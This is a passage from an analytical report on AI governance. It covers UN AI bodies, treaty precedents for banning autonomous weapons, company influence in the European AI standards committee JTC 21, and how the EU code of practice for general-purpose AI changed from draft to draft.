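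The General Assembly can adopt the text of a treaty by majority vote. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at a negotiating conference. Such a vote can overcome a state's objection to the text, but it does not oblige that state to follow the treaty.

### A scientific panel that can't recommend rules

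The Assembly has also given every state a say in two new bodies on civilian AI. Resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus in August 2025, set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years and speak for themselves rather than their governments. The UN Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The resolution excludes UN employees but not company employees, so it relies on disclosure to address the risk that an industry expert will present the evidence selectively.

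Governments negotiated tight limits on what the panel may do. It covers only non-military AI, so it can't assess autonomous weapons. It assesses existing research, and its annual report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, it could report that a common safety test misses half of all failures of a certain type, but it couldn't tell governments to require a better test.

The United States opposed the panel anyway, calling it an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Under the CCW's rules, the American objection alone would have stopped the appointments. The UN's climate panel has a similar limit on recommendations, and many governments would rather not have experts telling them what to do, so the limit isn't necessarily a result of American pressure.

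The Global Dialogue is open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs were to write a summary of the first meeting, and governments are to look for common understandings only around the second. Neither body therefore had the power to produce a rule by December 2026. Both may leave governments better informed, which would help smaller states that can't afford ten experts of their own. But because neither was asked to write rules, they provide almost no test of whether wide participation makes rules stronger.

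### Leaving the consensus forum

States that wanted to ban landmines faced a similar problem in 1996, when the CCW's members tightened their rules on mines but didn't ban anti-personnel mines, the kind a person sets off by stepping on them. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one outside the CCW. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-profit groups, worked closely with these governments and took part in the final talks in Oslo as an observer.

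In Oslo two thirds of the states could adopt a text over the objections of the rest. The United States asked for several exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when it didn't get them. The 1997 treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines and gives each member four years to destroy its stocks. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not.

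Talks on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, went much the same way. CCW members failed to agree in 2006 on a mandate to negotiate a ban, Norway started a separate process, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out again. The United States still affected the text because its allies wanted to keep fighting alongside it, so the treaty lets members take part in joint operations with states that might use cluster munitions.

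Those members later used the CCW's consensus rule themselves. In 2011 the United States and other large military powers supported a CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. It failed because about fifty states rejected it as weaker than the existing treaty, which this time gave the supporters of a strong rule the better fallback.

It is hard to say how much the campaigners' seats contributed to these two treaties. Their formal rights in Oslo were similar to those of Stop Killer Robots in Geneva. The bigger formal differences were that most of the governments had come because they wanted a ban, and that no single state could block one. Campaigners may have been essential earlier, in persuading governments to start a separate process. Bruun and colleagues name both treaties as possible models for rules on autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 the head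 of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway and other countries to prepare a similar process.

Whether leaving the talks is worthwhile depends on what consensus offers and what share of the weapons the absent states own. Suppose a consensus treaty would have coverage of 4 and apply to every state, while a treaty among willing states would have coverage of 8. If the absent states own a quarter of the weapons, the second treaty achieves 8 × ¾ = 6, which is better than 4. If they own more than half, it achieves less than 4. But if consensus can produce coverage of only 1, the willing states do better on their own unless the absent states own more than seven eighths of the weapons.

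This calculation leaves out how states inside and outside a treaty affect each other. States outside it sometimes change their behaviour too. In the 25 years after the landmine treaty, the only publicly known US use of anti-personnel mines was in Afghanistan in 2002. Member states may also decide that restraint is too dangerous while a neighbour keeps the weapon. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have now withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

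Autonomous weapons are a harder case than mines because the states most likely to stay out probably own a large share of the most advanced systems, and they expect these weapons to matter far more in a future war than mines did in 1997. That was a good reason to stay in the CCW while it might still produce a moderate treaty. It is much weaker after November 2026, because the members haven't agreed that the instrument will contain any prohibitions, and the United States and Russia can each block any later attempt to add them.

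## Company experts in the European AI standards committee

Governments wrote the texts in Strasbourg and Geneva, but employees of AI companies help write the rules their own products will have to meet in JTC 21, the European committee that drafts technical standards for the AI Act. If letting companies take part weakens rules, the effect should be visible in this committee's work.

The influence of company experts on the committee is hard to check, because the committee keeps its drafts, minutes and members' employers confidential. In the best-documented dispute, over an international standard called ISO/IEC 42001, the version that large technology companies reportedly wanted turned out to be unusable for the EU AI Act. The dispute also delayed part of the committee's work by more than a year.

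### How a clause becomes a standard

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021 and divided it into five working groups. A clause on checking training data for bias, for example, would normally go through these stages:

1. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, appoint experts to a working group. The experts speak there for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. Drafting often begins with an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a starting point.
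2. The group discusses comments until its convenor, who chairs it, judges that it has reached consensus.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national body without joining it, and the national bodies vote.
4. The group works through the comments, and the national bodies take a second, formal vote.
5. The Commission decides whether the finished standard gives a presumption of conformity.

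Each national body decides its position in a "mirror committee" of its members, who usually pay a fee. Companies can therefore influence a standard twice, through their experts in the working groups and through the mirror committees that decide how a country votes.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* gives the fullest account of how this works in practice. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it is not neutral. It spoke to more than ten people active in European AI standards. Many spoke anonymously, but Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee, was among those who gave their names.

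### One company in several delegations

A company can join the standards body of any country where it has a branch. A developer with offices in seven European countries can therefore pay seven membership fees, sit on seven mirror committees and get each country to appoint one of its employees to the same working group. When these employees speak, they are identified only by name and country.

One expert with long experience told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points. It looked like consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer federation BEUC, had also seen an expert defend a comment from a colleague in another country's delegation.

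A convenor has to judge how much opposition there is before declaring a consensus. If eight of twenty experts object to a clause, the clause seems to have a serious problem, but if seven of those eight work for one company, only two organisations have objected. The group also learns little from the company's other six experts after hearing the first, since experts with the same bias don't correct one another.

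Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, which makes company involvement harder to see. The Observatory's sources suggested that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. Nobody outside the committee can check how often this happens.

Only a few national bodies publish who sits on the mirror committees that decide their votes. In the French committee, more than half the members come from industry and 4 percent from civil society. The British committee has 89 members, two of them from civil society. In the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 members come from industry, and branches of the electronics company Philips alone outnumber the civil society organisations.

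Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation have to present their national committee's agreed position, but one JTC 21 expert said they could still exert influence: "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object." The minutes would record only the abstention.

Even when company experts are in the majority, they may not share a position. DEKRA, which has two known experts on the committee, sells product inspection and certification, so it could gain business from rules that software developers would find expensive.

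### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who said they worked on JTC 21 or whose colleagues said so. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The Observatory's article doesn't give a category for the remaining 29.

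In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cites a different count, from a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent to the experts in March 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group. According to the Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee. The reply gives no exact figures, and only participants can open the platform that holds the results.

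| | Observatory's count | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | By January 2025 | From March 2025 |
| Method | Public profiles and posts | Experts' own answers |
| People covered | 143 | Not stated |
| Companies and consultancies | 55% | Not stated |
| Academia and think tanks | 16% | Part of "more than half" |
| Civil society | 9% | Part of "more than half" |

These results could describe much the same committee, despite looking contradictory, if they classify consultants differently. A consultant who fills in a questionnaire may well tick "independent". If the Observatory's 24 consultants were counted outside the business group, and none of the 29 uncategorised people worked for a company, 89 of the 143 people, or 62 percent, would count as non-industry.

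Each method also has its own bias. Consultants and company staff have more commercial reason than civil servants to mention the committee on LinkedIn, although the Observatory saw no reason to expect such a difference. A questionnaire about diversity may get more answers from people who care about diversity. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials put the number of registered experts above 200, so the Observatory's list missed at least a quarter of them. They also acknowledge that industry "still represents the majority of participants", which is hard to reconcile with what the Commission told the Ombudsman a year later. The membership may have changed in between, or the Commission may have adopted the questionnaire's categories.

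Neither count measures influence. An officer on one national AI committee told the Observatory that about twenty people there keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. Adding a hundred academics who rarely attend would raise the share of academics on the committee without changing its drafts.

The Observatory's count also only weakly supports its claim that the largest technology companies dominate. It found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, together about a tenth of the list. The claim depends mainly on insiders' accounts of who turns up prepared and who speaks. These accounts may be a better guide than the numbers, but they are much harder to verify.

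Better data would have to include each expert's employer, but the Commission says the platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. At meetings, CEN and CENELEC also read out a code of conduct under which participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use what they heard there. Researchers therefore can't match a change in a draft to the company or group that asked for it, although they could partly do this for governments in the Council of Europe talks.

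### Seats for unions, consumers and small businesses

EU law reserves a place in standards work for four organisations, which represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. They can speak and comment but not vote. The European Commission gives the average EU funding they receive each year:

| Organisation | Represents | EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the group on risk and quality management |
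| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group |

These sums have to pay for all of an organisation's standards work, not only its work on AI. A Commission evaluation found that the money covers most of the organisations' costs, but that the length of the process and the cost of taking part still make it hard for them to contribute. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that gathering everyone's feedback and attending the meetings was a full-time job alone. A participant from another non-profit group waited nine months for access to documents.

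The groups still hold some important positions. Small Business Standards convenes the working group responsible for several of the standards that matter most to companies, and the convenor decides when the group has reached consensus. But Small Business Standards doesn't reliably counter large companies, because small firms also want compliance to be cheap. They oppose large companies mainly on rules whose fixed costs only a large company can absorb.

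Public-interest experts told the Observatory that, in the working groups, they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. Dornier was more cautious and said that it would be clear only after the votes whether they had succeeded.

### Procedures instead of results

Critics' main complaint about the drafts is that they tell companies which steps to take without saying what result they must achieve.

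Suppose a company sells hiring software that wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified men and 25 percent of qualified women. A standard based on results might allow a gap of no more than 5 percentage points, and the software would fail. A standard based on procedures might require the company to measure the gap, record it and consider ways to reduce it. The company could do all this and still sell software with a 15-point gap. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, warned the Observatory about such outcomes. Hallensleben agreed that a focus on process makes it harder to enforce a result, and said that many stakeholders prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

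Companies may have encouraged the committee to write procedural standards, but there were other reasons to do so. Standards bodies wrote such standards long before AI, and Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system, which is by nature a set of procedures. The Act also requires the risk left after a company's precautions to be acceptable, but it doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. Somebody would have to choose a number like the 5 points in the example, and a committee of engineers has good reason to avoid such a political decision even if no company asks it to.

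The Commission has pushed for the opposite. In its checklist for assessing standards, it asks for reproducible tests, wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements that apply to the product rather than to the company's competence or resources. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. Outsiders can't see the drafts, so they can't tell whether companies had kept the detail out or nobody had yet written it.

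### Texts that arrive from the international level

JTC 21 draws some of its standards from two global bodies, ISO and IEC. CEN and CENELEC have agreements with these bodies that give priority to international standards where they meet European needs. By late 2023, 35 percent of CEN's standards had been adopted from ISO, and 81 percent of CENELEC's from IEC. In autumn 2024, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC texts.

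The Observatory could identify the editors of seven of those international texts, and six of them represented companies. An editor controls the working draft, so a company can settle much of the wording before JTC 21 sees it. Consumer and union groups with a seat in JTC 21 don't automatically get one in SC 42, the international AI committee, and would need far more money to attend both.

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli's *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the source of the survey of companies described earlier, explains that Europeans had the advantage in product standards because each European country had one national body to gather its companies' views and pass them on, while American companies had to work through many competing organisations. A multinational with staff in SC 42 and in several European mirror committees gets the same advantages from inside the European system, even if its headquarters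 are in the United States. It learns of a text early and can coordinate its experts across countries.

Büthe and Mattli's theory would therefore predict that companies with such a network do well in JTC 21. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the best test of this prediction.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. SC 42 wrote it before the AI Act was final, with a Microsoft employee as editor, and the same person became JTC 21's editor for this subject. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use the standard for the Act's quality-management requirement. This would have made compliance much cheaper for companies that already followed the standard.

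The standard fitted the Act badly for two reasons. It deals with how an organisation runs its processes, while the Act regulates products. It also treats risk as risk to the organisation. Suppose a bank expects its lending software to bring in 5 million euros in profit and 1 million euros in complaints and legal costs from people it wrongly refuses. As a risk to the bank, the software looks acceptable. Under the Act, the risk that matters is harm to the people refused, which the bank's profit doesn't reduce. The expert from both committees said that nobody had challenged the international definition of risk until JTC 21 had to read it alongside a law.

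The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The experts eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and replacing the rest. The Commission separately ruled that 42001 couldn't meet the Act's requirement.

This compromise produced a new draft, prEN 18286. The working group agreed on it unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (November 2025). CEN and CENELEC are also in the process of adopting 42001 itself as a European standard. Companies will still be able to use 42001, but only prEN 18286 is meant to show compliance with the Act's requirement.

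This case counts against the view that industry seats determine the text. The companies had the editor, an early start and a finished document, and they still didn't get the result they reportedly wanted. They may have kept part of it, since the new draft reuses some of the old one. The Commission's power to refuse to cite the standard in the Official Journal probably mattered most, because without that citation the standard would give no presumption of conformity and would be of little use to the companies that wanted it. An expert who made the same objection without the Commission's support might have lost. In SC 42, where no regulator had to approve the text, the company-friendly definition passed without a challenge.

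### The decision to speed up

By autumn 2025 the standards were badly late. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC first stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Act. In mid-October they went further. CEN and CENELEC describe an exceptional package meant to deliver the key standards by the last quarter of 2026. It had two main parts:

- A small drafting group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments.
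- If the national bodies voted for a draft at public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the second, formal vote.

The change to voting also affects how comments are handled. Suppose a consumer group reports during the enquiry that a bias test misses discrimination against older people. Normally the working group would deal with the comment, and a national body that disliked the answer could vote against the final text. Under the exception, a draft that had already won enough votes could be published with the flaw, and the comment would be left for the next version.

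Companies also lose some influence, because industry is well represented in the mirror committees that would have cast the second vote. The choice of drafters could matter more, because people "already active" in the committee tend to be those with the time and money to attend. This favours large companies, though ANEC's and ETUC's experts could also qualify. CEN and CENELEC said that they had consulted the four organisations with reserved seats, that the working groups would still see each draft, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. That makes the process considerably more open than the Council of Europe's drafting group, whose papers observers had trouble sharing.

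Some experts in the working groups objected anyway. ETUC reports that the chair then prepared a plan with the convenors and project leaders that took the experts' concerns into account, but it doesn't describe the concerns or the changes. The calendar the committee adopted in November still included meetings to resolve comments after each enquiry, with strict time limits, which suggests the committee still intended to answer comments before publication.

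About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for that November meeting in Copenhagen. The December edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gives the state of the main drafts:

| Subject | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | In public enquiry until 22 January 2026 |
| Transparency, logging and human oversight | Enquiry planned for 23 January |
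| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry planned for 11 February |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry planned by February |
| Risk management | Group reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider the text |
| Cybersecurity | Drafters rewriting it after a Commission review |
| Quality of datasets, and bias | No complete working draft yet |

The subjects closest to discrimination were thus among the furthest behind. On datasets, the committee was still asking for more contributions.

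Commission officials are observers in JTC 21 and have no vote, but they can have a large influence on its standards. After they found that the cybersecurity draft didn't yet meet the conditions for a reference in the Official Journal, the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. The Commission then announced that it would assess every requested standard before its public enquiry, so drafters now need to satisfy its officials before a draft goes to a vote.

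By 12 February 2026 the Official Journal still listed none of the standards.

### Why company seats might slow a committee

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies deliberately delayed the work because they preferred to keep standards at the international level. The Commission blames a shortage of technical expertise. Both could be partly right, but there is also an economic explanation that would hold even if nobody wanted a delay.

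Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that writes many of the internet's technical standards by consensus. Its standards took longer to finish between 1993 and 2003, as companies built businesses on the internet. Simcoe used the email addresses in each working group's discussions to estimate how much of the participation was commercial, and found that groups with more of it took longer to agree on standards. He also compared the standards with documents that the same organisation published without making them standards. Those documents should have slowed down in the same way if the technology had simply become harder to write about, but they did not.

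Companies with competing products each gain if their own design becomes the standard, so each has a reason to hold out for a while, even though all would benefit from an early agreement. For example, two companies that would each gain 10 million euros from winning such a dispute may both accept months of delay that cost them 1 million.

The fight over 42001 fits this pattern, since some companies wanted a standard they had already helped write and others had reason to want a different one. But it can't explain most of the delay in JTC 21, because quality management was the first of the requested standards to reach public enquiry, despite the lost year. The other standards held everything up, and there is no comparable account of a company blocking agreement on them. Writing technical requirements for fundamental rights was also new to the committee, and would probably have been slow whoever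 its members were.

Whether companies benefit from a late standard depends on whether their legal duties begin before it is ready. Suppose complying with the Act costs a developer 2 million euros a year with a standard and 3 million without one. If the duties begin on a fixed date, a late standard costs the developer an extra million a year, so it should want the committee to hurry. If legislators postpone the duties until the standard is ready, each year of delay saves the developer 2 million.

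### How late standards moved the Act's dates

The Commission had asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The original timetable gave the committee until 2025 to finish them. The duties for standalone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2027.

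The October 2025 plan aimed to deliver the standards in the last quarter of 2026. Even on that schedule, companies with standalone systems would have had to comply before the standards were ready. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed making the high-risk duties depend on whether standards and other support were available.

That would have given companies the incentive in the second half of the example, since slowing the committee would also have delayed the duties. The final law has fixed dates, which removes most of this incentive. A company could still hope that another delay would persuade the EU to move the dates again.

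The Council, where EU governments sit, gave the changes final approval in June 2026, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The date for standalone systems is now December 2027, sixteen months later than the original, and the date for systems built into products is August 2028, a year later than the original.

Someone whom a hiring system wrongly rejects in early 2027 will have weaker legal protection than the original Act would have given, whatever the standards eventually say. But it is uncertain how far company seats on the committee caused this. Companies contributed to at least one dispute in the committee, but the committee was also late for other reasons, and the Commission faced heavy lobbying outside the committee to simplify the Act. The Commission could have kept the original dates and issued guidance,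 or written its own "common specifications", which the Act allows as a substitute for standards. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for such specifications at that stage, though it might reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, so the committee had little reason to fear that the Commission would take over its work.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes, and to ensure balanced membership. It suggested copying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

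European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened case 1974/2025 on 26 September 2025 with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor those bodies' work in detail. In March 2024, the court confirmed that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them.

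The European Commission replied that this applies only to finished standards with a reference in the Official Journal. It said that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also rejected applying the expert-group rules to JTC 21, because they require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argued that this would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committee of their knowledge.

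That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest but a poor one against disclosing them, because a committee could publish each expert's employer and still let them all take part. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. CEN and CENELEC don't sell lists of employers, so the commercial objection is much weaker for such a list than for the drafts. Some experts may have privacy concerns, which the Commission had raised earlier.

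Anjinho seems to have seen the same gap. According to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, by 30 April 2026 the Commission had clarified how it monitored the committee and what it had done to make it inclusive, but transparency remained unresolved. The Court had not said whether the public also has an overriding interest in agendas, minutes and lists of participants, so Anjinho asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally require.

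The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the result in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

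The decision clears the Commission of administrative failings. The inquiry covered the Commission's conduct, not the wording of the drafts, so it doesn't settle whether companies dominate JTC 21. The decision's reasoning fits the dispute over 42001, in which the Commission's review mattered more than the balance of seats.

The Commission may soon have a better way to act on the suggestions. It has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standards (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Parliament and the Council could use the new regulation to require standards bodies to publish who employs their experts. Researchers could then at least count how many of the experts who agree in a working group have the same employer.

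## Model providers and the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Company employees help write the drafts in JTC 21, but the EU had thirteen outside experts draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Model providers could comment on the drafts like every other participant, but they also had their own workshops with the experts. The third draft moved closer to the providers' positions on discrimination and copyright, and campaigners concluded that the extra access had influenced the draft. One change closely matches a request from Google and Microsoft, though it is much less clear that they got it through the workshops.

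### Who wrote the code, and who could talk to them

The AI Office picked five chairs and eight vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) write in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, "including absence of financial interests". One of their four working groups dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

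The chairs published their first draft on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The final text followed on 10 July, after the Act's deadline of 2 May. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft and until 15 January, over the Christmas holidays, to comment on the second. The chairs admitted that they had not had time to consider all the feedback on the first draft before publishing the second.

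Nearly a thousand stakeholders could join the working group meetings on the first draft, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI* (2024). In *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, participants describe submitting questions in advance through an app, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular. During a meeting, participants could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or write comments.

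Model providers could also attend workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that those organisations never received the promised minutes. Civil society groups asked for their own workshop and got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 recalls officials saying at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

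Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right about the numbers, since the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations and invited only thirty-odd providers to the workshops. But nobody voted on the code, so being outnumbered did Google very little harm. A participant's influence depended on whether the chairs heard and believed its arguments, and the workshops gave providers far more time than other participants to make theirs.

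The chairs openly list the workshops among the main features of the process, along with two rounds of written comments (the second drew 354 submissions) and meetings with EU governments and members of the European Parliament. They also had a good reason to hold the workshops, since they needed the providers' knowledge of testing. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act hadn't required the AI Office to include civil society at all. These reasons justify consulting providers separately, but they don't explain why the other participants couldn't see the minutes.

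The investigation also looked at the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS, which the Commission had paid to help run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and the largest technology companies were paying members of CEPS. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the campaigners prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about these ties. Insiders said that the contractors organised meetings, collected questions and summarised written comments for the chairs. The summaries could hide good objections if they were biased, but the investigation gives no example of bias.

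### How five provisions changed

From the second draft on, the code required every provider of an advanced model to assess some systemic risks but only to consider others. The table calls the first group the main list.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to fundamental rights | Large-scale discrimination on the main list | Large-scale illegal discrimination on the main list | Discrimination moved to "potential consideration" | Off the main list, but providers must check for rights risks |
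| Child sexual abuse material | Not on the main list | Providers must consider it | "Potential consideration" | Named as an example of what providers must check for |
| Outside evaluation | Independent assessment, details open | Separate commitment | Required before release, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions |
| Public transparency | Publish risk documents, with redactions | Public version of the risk report, with redactions | Publish where needed to assess or reduce risk | Publish summaries, where needed for the same purpose |
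| Copyright in datasets bought or taken from others | Policy on suppliers' compliance | Due diligence, by reasonable efforts | Reasonable efforts to get information | No separate duty |

Rights groups lost the most between the second and third drafts. The second draft committed providers to assessing whether a model could cause large-scale illegal discrimination, for example because many employers built hiring tools on it. The third draft required this only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that the providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

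### What the companies had asked for

The best evidence of company influence concerns discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination should move to the optional risks. The change appeared in the third draft. The evidence from the Council of Europe does not show such a match between a specific request and a result for any company.

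The two companies had sent these papers to EU member states, whose officials met the chairs through the AI Board. The companies may have made the same argument in the workshops, but outsiders can't tell without minutes. If the papers had the effect, the companies could have achieved it without attending any workshops. The identical wording suggests that they coordinated, or that both copied from a third party such as a trade association.

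Copyright attracted the heaviest lobbying. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, told a Swedish ministry that the copyright chapter was "make or break". Google and Microsoft objected in particular to requirements to check the copyright status of third-party datasets and to ensure lawful access to protected works. They argued that these requirements would reverse the burden of proof by making providers show they had done nothing wrong. The third draft weakened the dataset requirement, and the final text dropped it.

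Even so, the investigation makes the change in the third draft look larger than it was. It contrasts a duty of "due diligence" with mere "reasonable efforts". But the second draft, by Oliver and colleagues, already defined due diligence as "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to get assurances from the supplier and judge whether they were plausible. It also ruled out checking datasets work by work. The third draft required less of providers, but the second had not required them to strictly guarantee that the data was clean.

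There is much less evidence on the other three provisions. The investigation doesn't report any company asking for weaker treatment of child sexual abuse material or less publication of risk reports. Civil society groups protested when the third draft made addressing child sexual abuse material optional. A non-profit representative saw companies push back on outside evaluation, though far less than on copyright, and that duty stayed in the code.

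### What else could explain the changes

The Act's wording explains part of the change on discrimination. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with actual or reasonably foreseeable effects, and the third draft's two conditions come almost word for word from this definition. A simple scoring program can discriminate against women as easily as an advanced model can, so a chair could honestly conclude that the risk of discrimination isn't specific to advanced capabilities.

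But the same definition includes effects on fundamental rights, and in December the chairs had decided that large-scale illegal discrimination met the definition. The Act didn't change between December and March, so something else must have changed the chairs' minds, and Google and Microsoft had been making this argument. If the argument persuaded them on its merits, the companies still had influence, though of a kind that's harder to object to.

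Other participants thought the chairs had misread the law. In March, a group of current and former members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quotes their accusation that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" what lawmakers had agreed.

The AI Office may also have wanted a shorter list for its own reasons. In a note in the second draft, it suggested that the list of risks might fit better in its guidelines, because the definition had to be the same for all providers, including those that didn't sign.

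The change to public transparency follows the Act more closely. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, but it doesn't require them to publish their risk assessments. The chairs could therefore defend requiring publication only where it helped to assess or reduce risk, and they added that condition. The duty to check suppliers' data also went further than the Act, which requires a policy for complying with copyright law and respecting opt-outs. Google and Microsoft complained that the code went beyond the Act, and their complaint was reasonable on these points.

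Pressure from the United States is a weaker explanation than it first seems. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs over foreign fines and taxes on American technology companies, and Vice President Vance attacked European regulation at a summit in Paris, where Virkkunen promised that the code would add no "extra burden". These events came a month before the third draft, so they could have affected it. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the American mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission against the code. But the letter became public in late April, more than a month after the third draft, and the changes that followed went partly in the opposite direction.

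### What the final text restored or kept

The final code lists four systemic risks that every provider of an advanced model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination did not return to this list. But providers must also follow a set process to identify other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and the code names discrimination and child sexual abuse material as examples. A provider may still conclude that a risk isn't systemic for its model, but it is no longer free to skip the assessment.

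The campaigners' investigation came out in April 2025, so it doesn't cover this partial recovery. The chairs wrote the final version in private after the last round of comments. Rights groups and members of parliament had protested by then, and either may have persuaded the chairs, who may also have had their own doubts.

The final code also kept the requirement for outside evaluation, a costly duty that companies had resisted. Before releasing an advanced model, a provider must have qualified independent evaluators test it, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The second exception could become a loophole, because few organisations can test such models.

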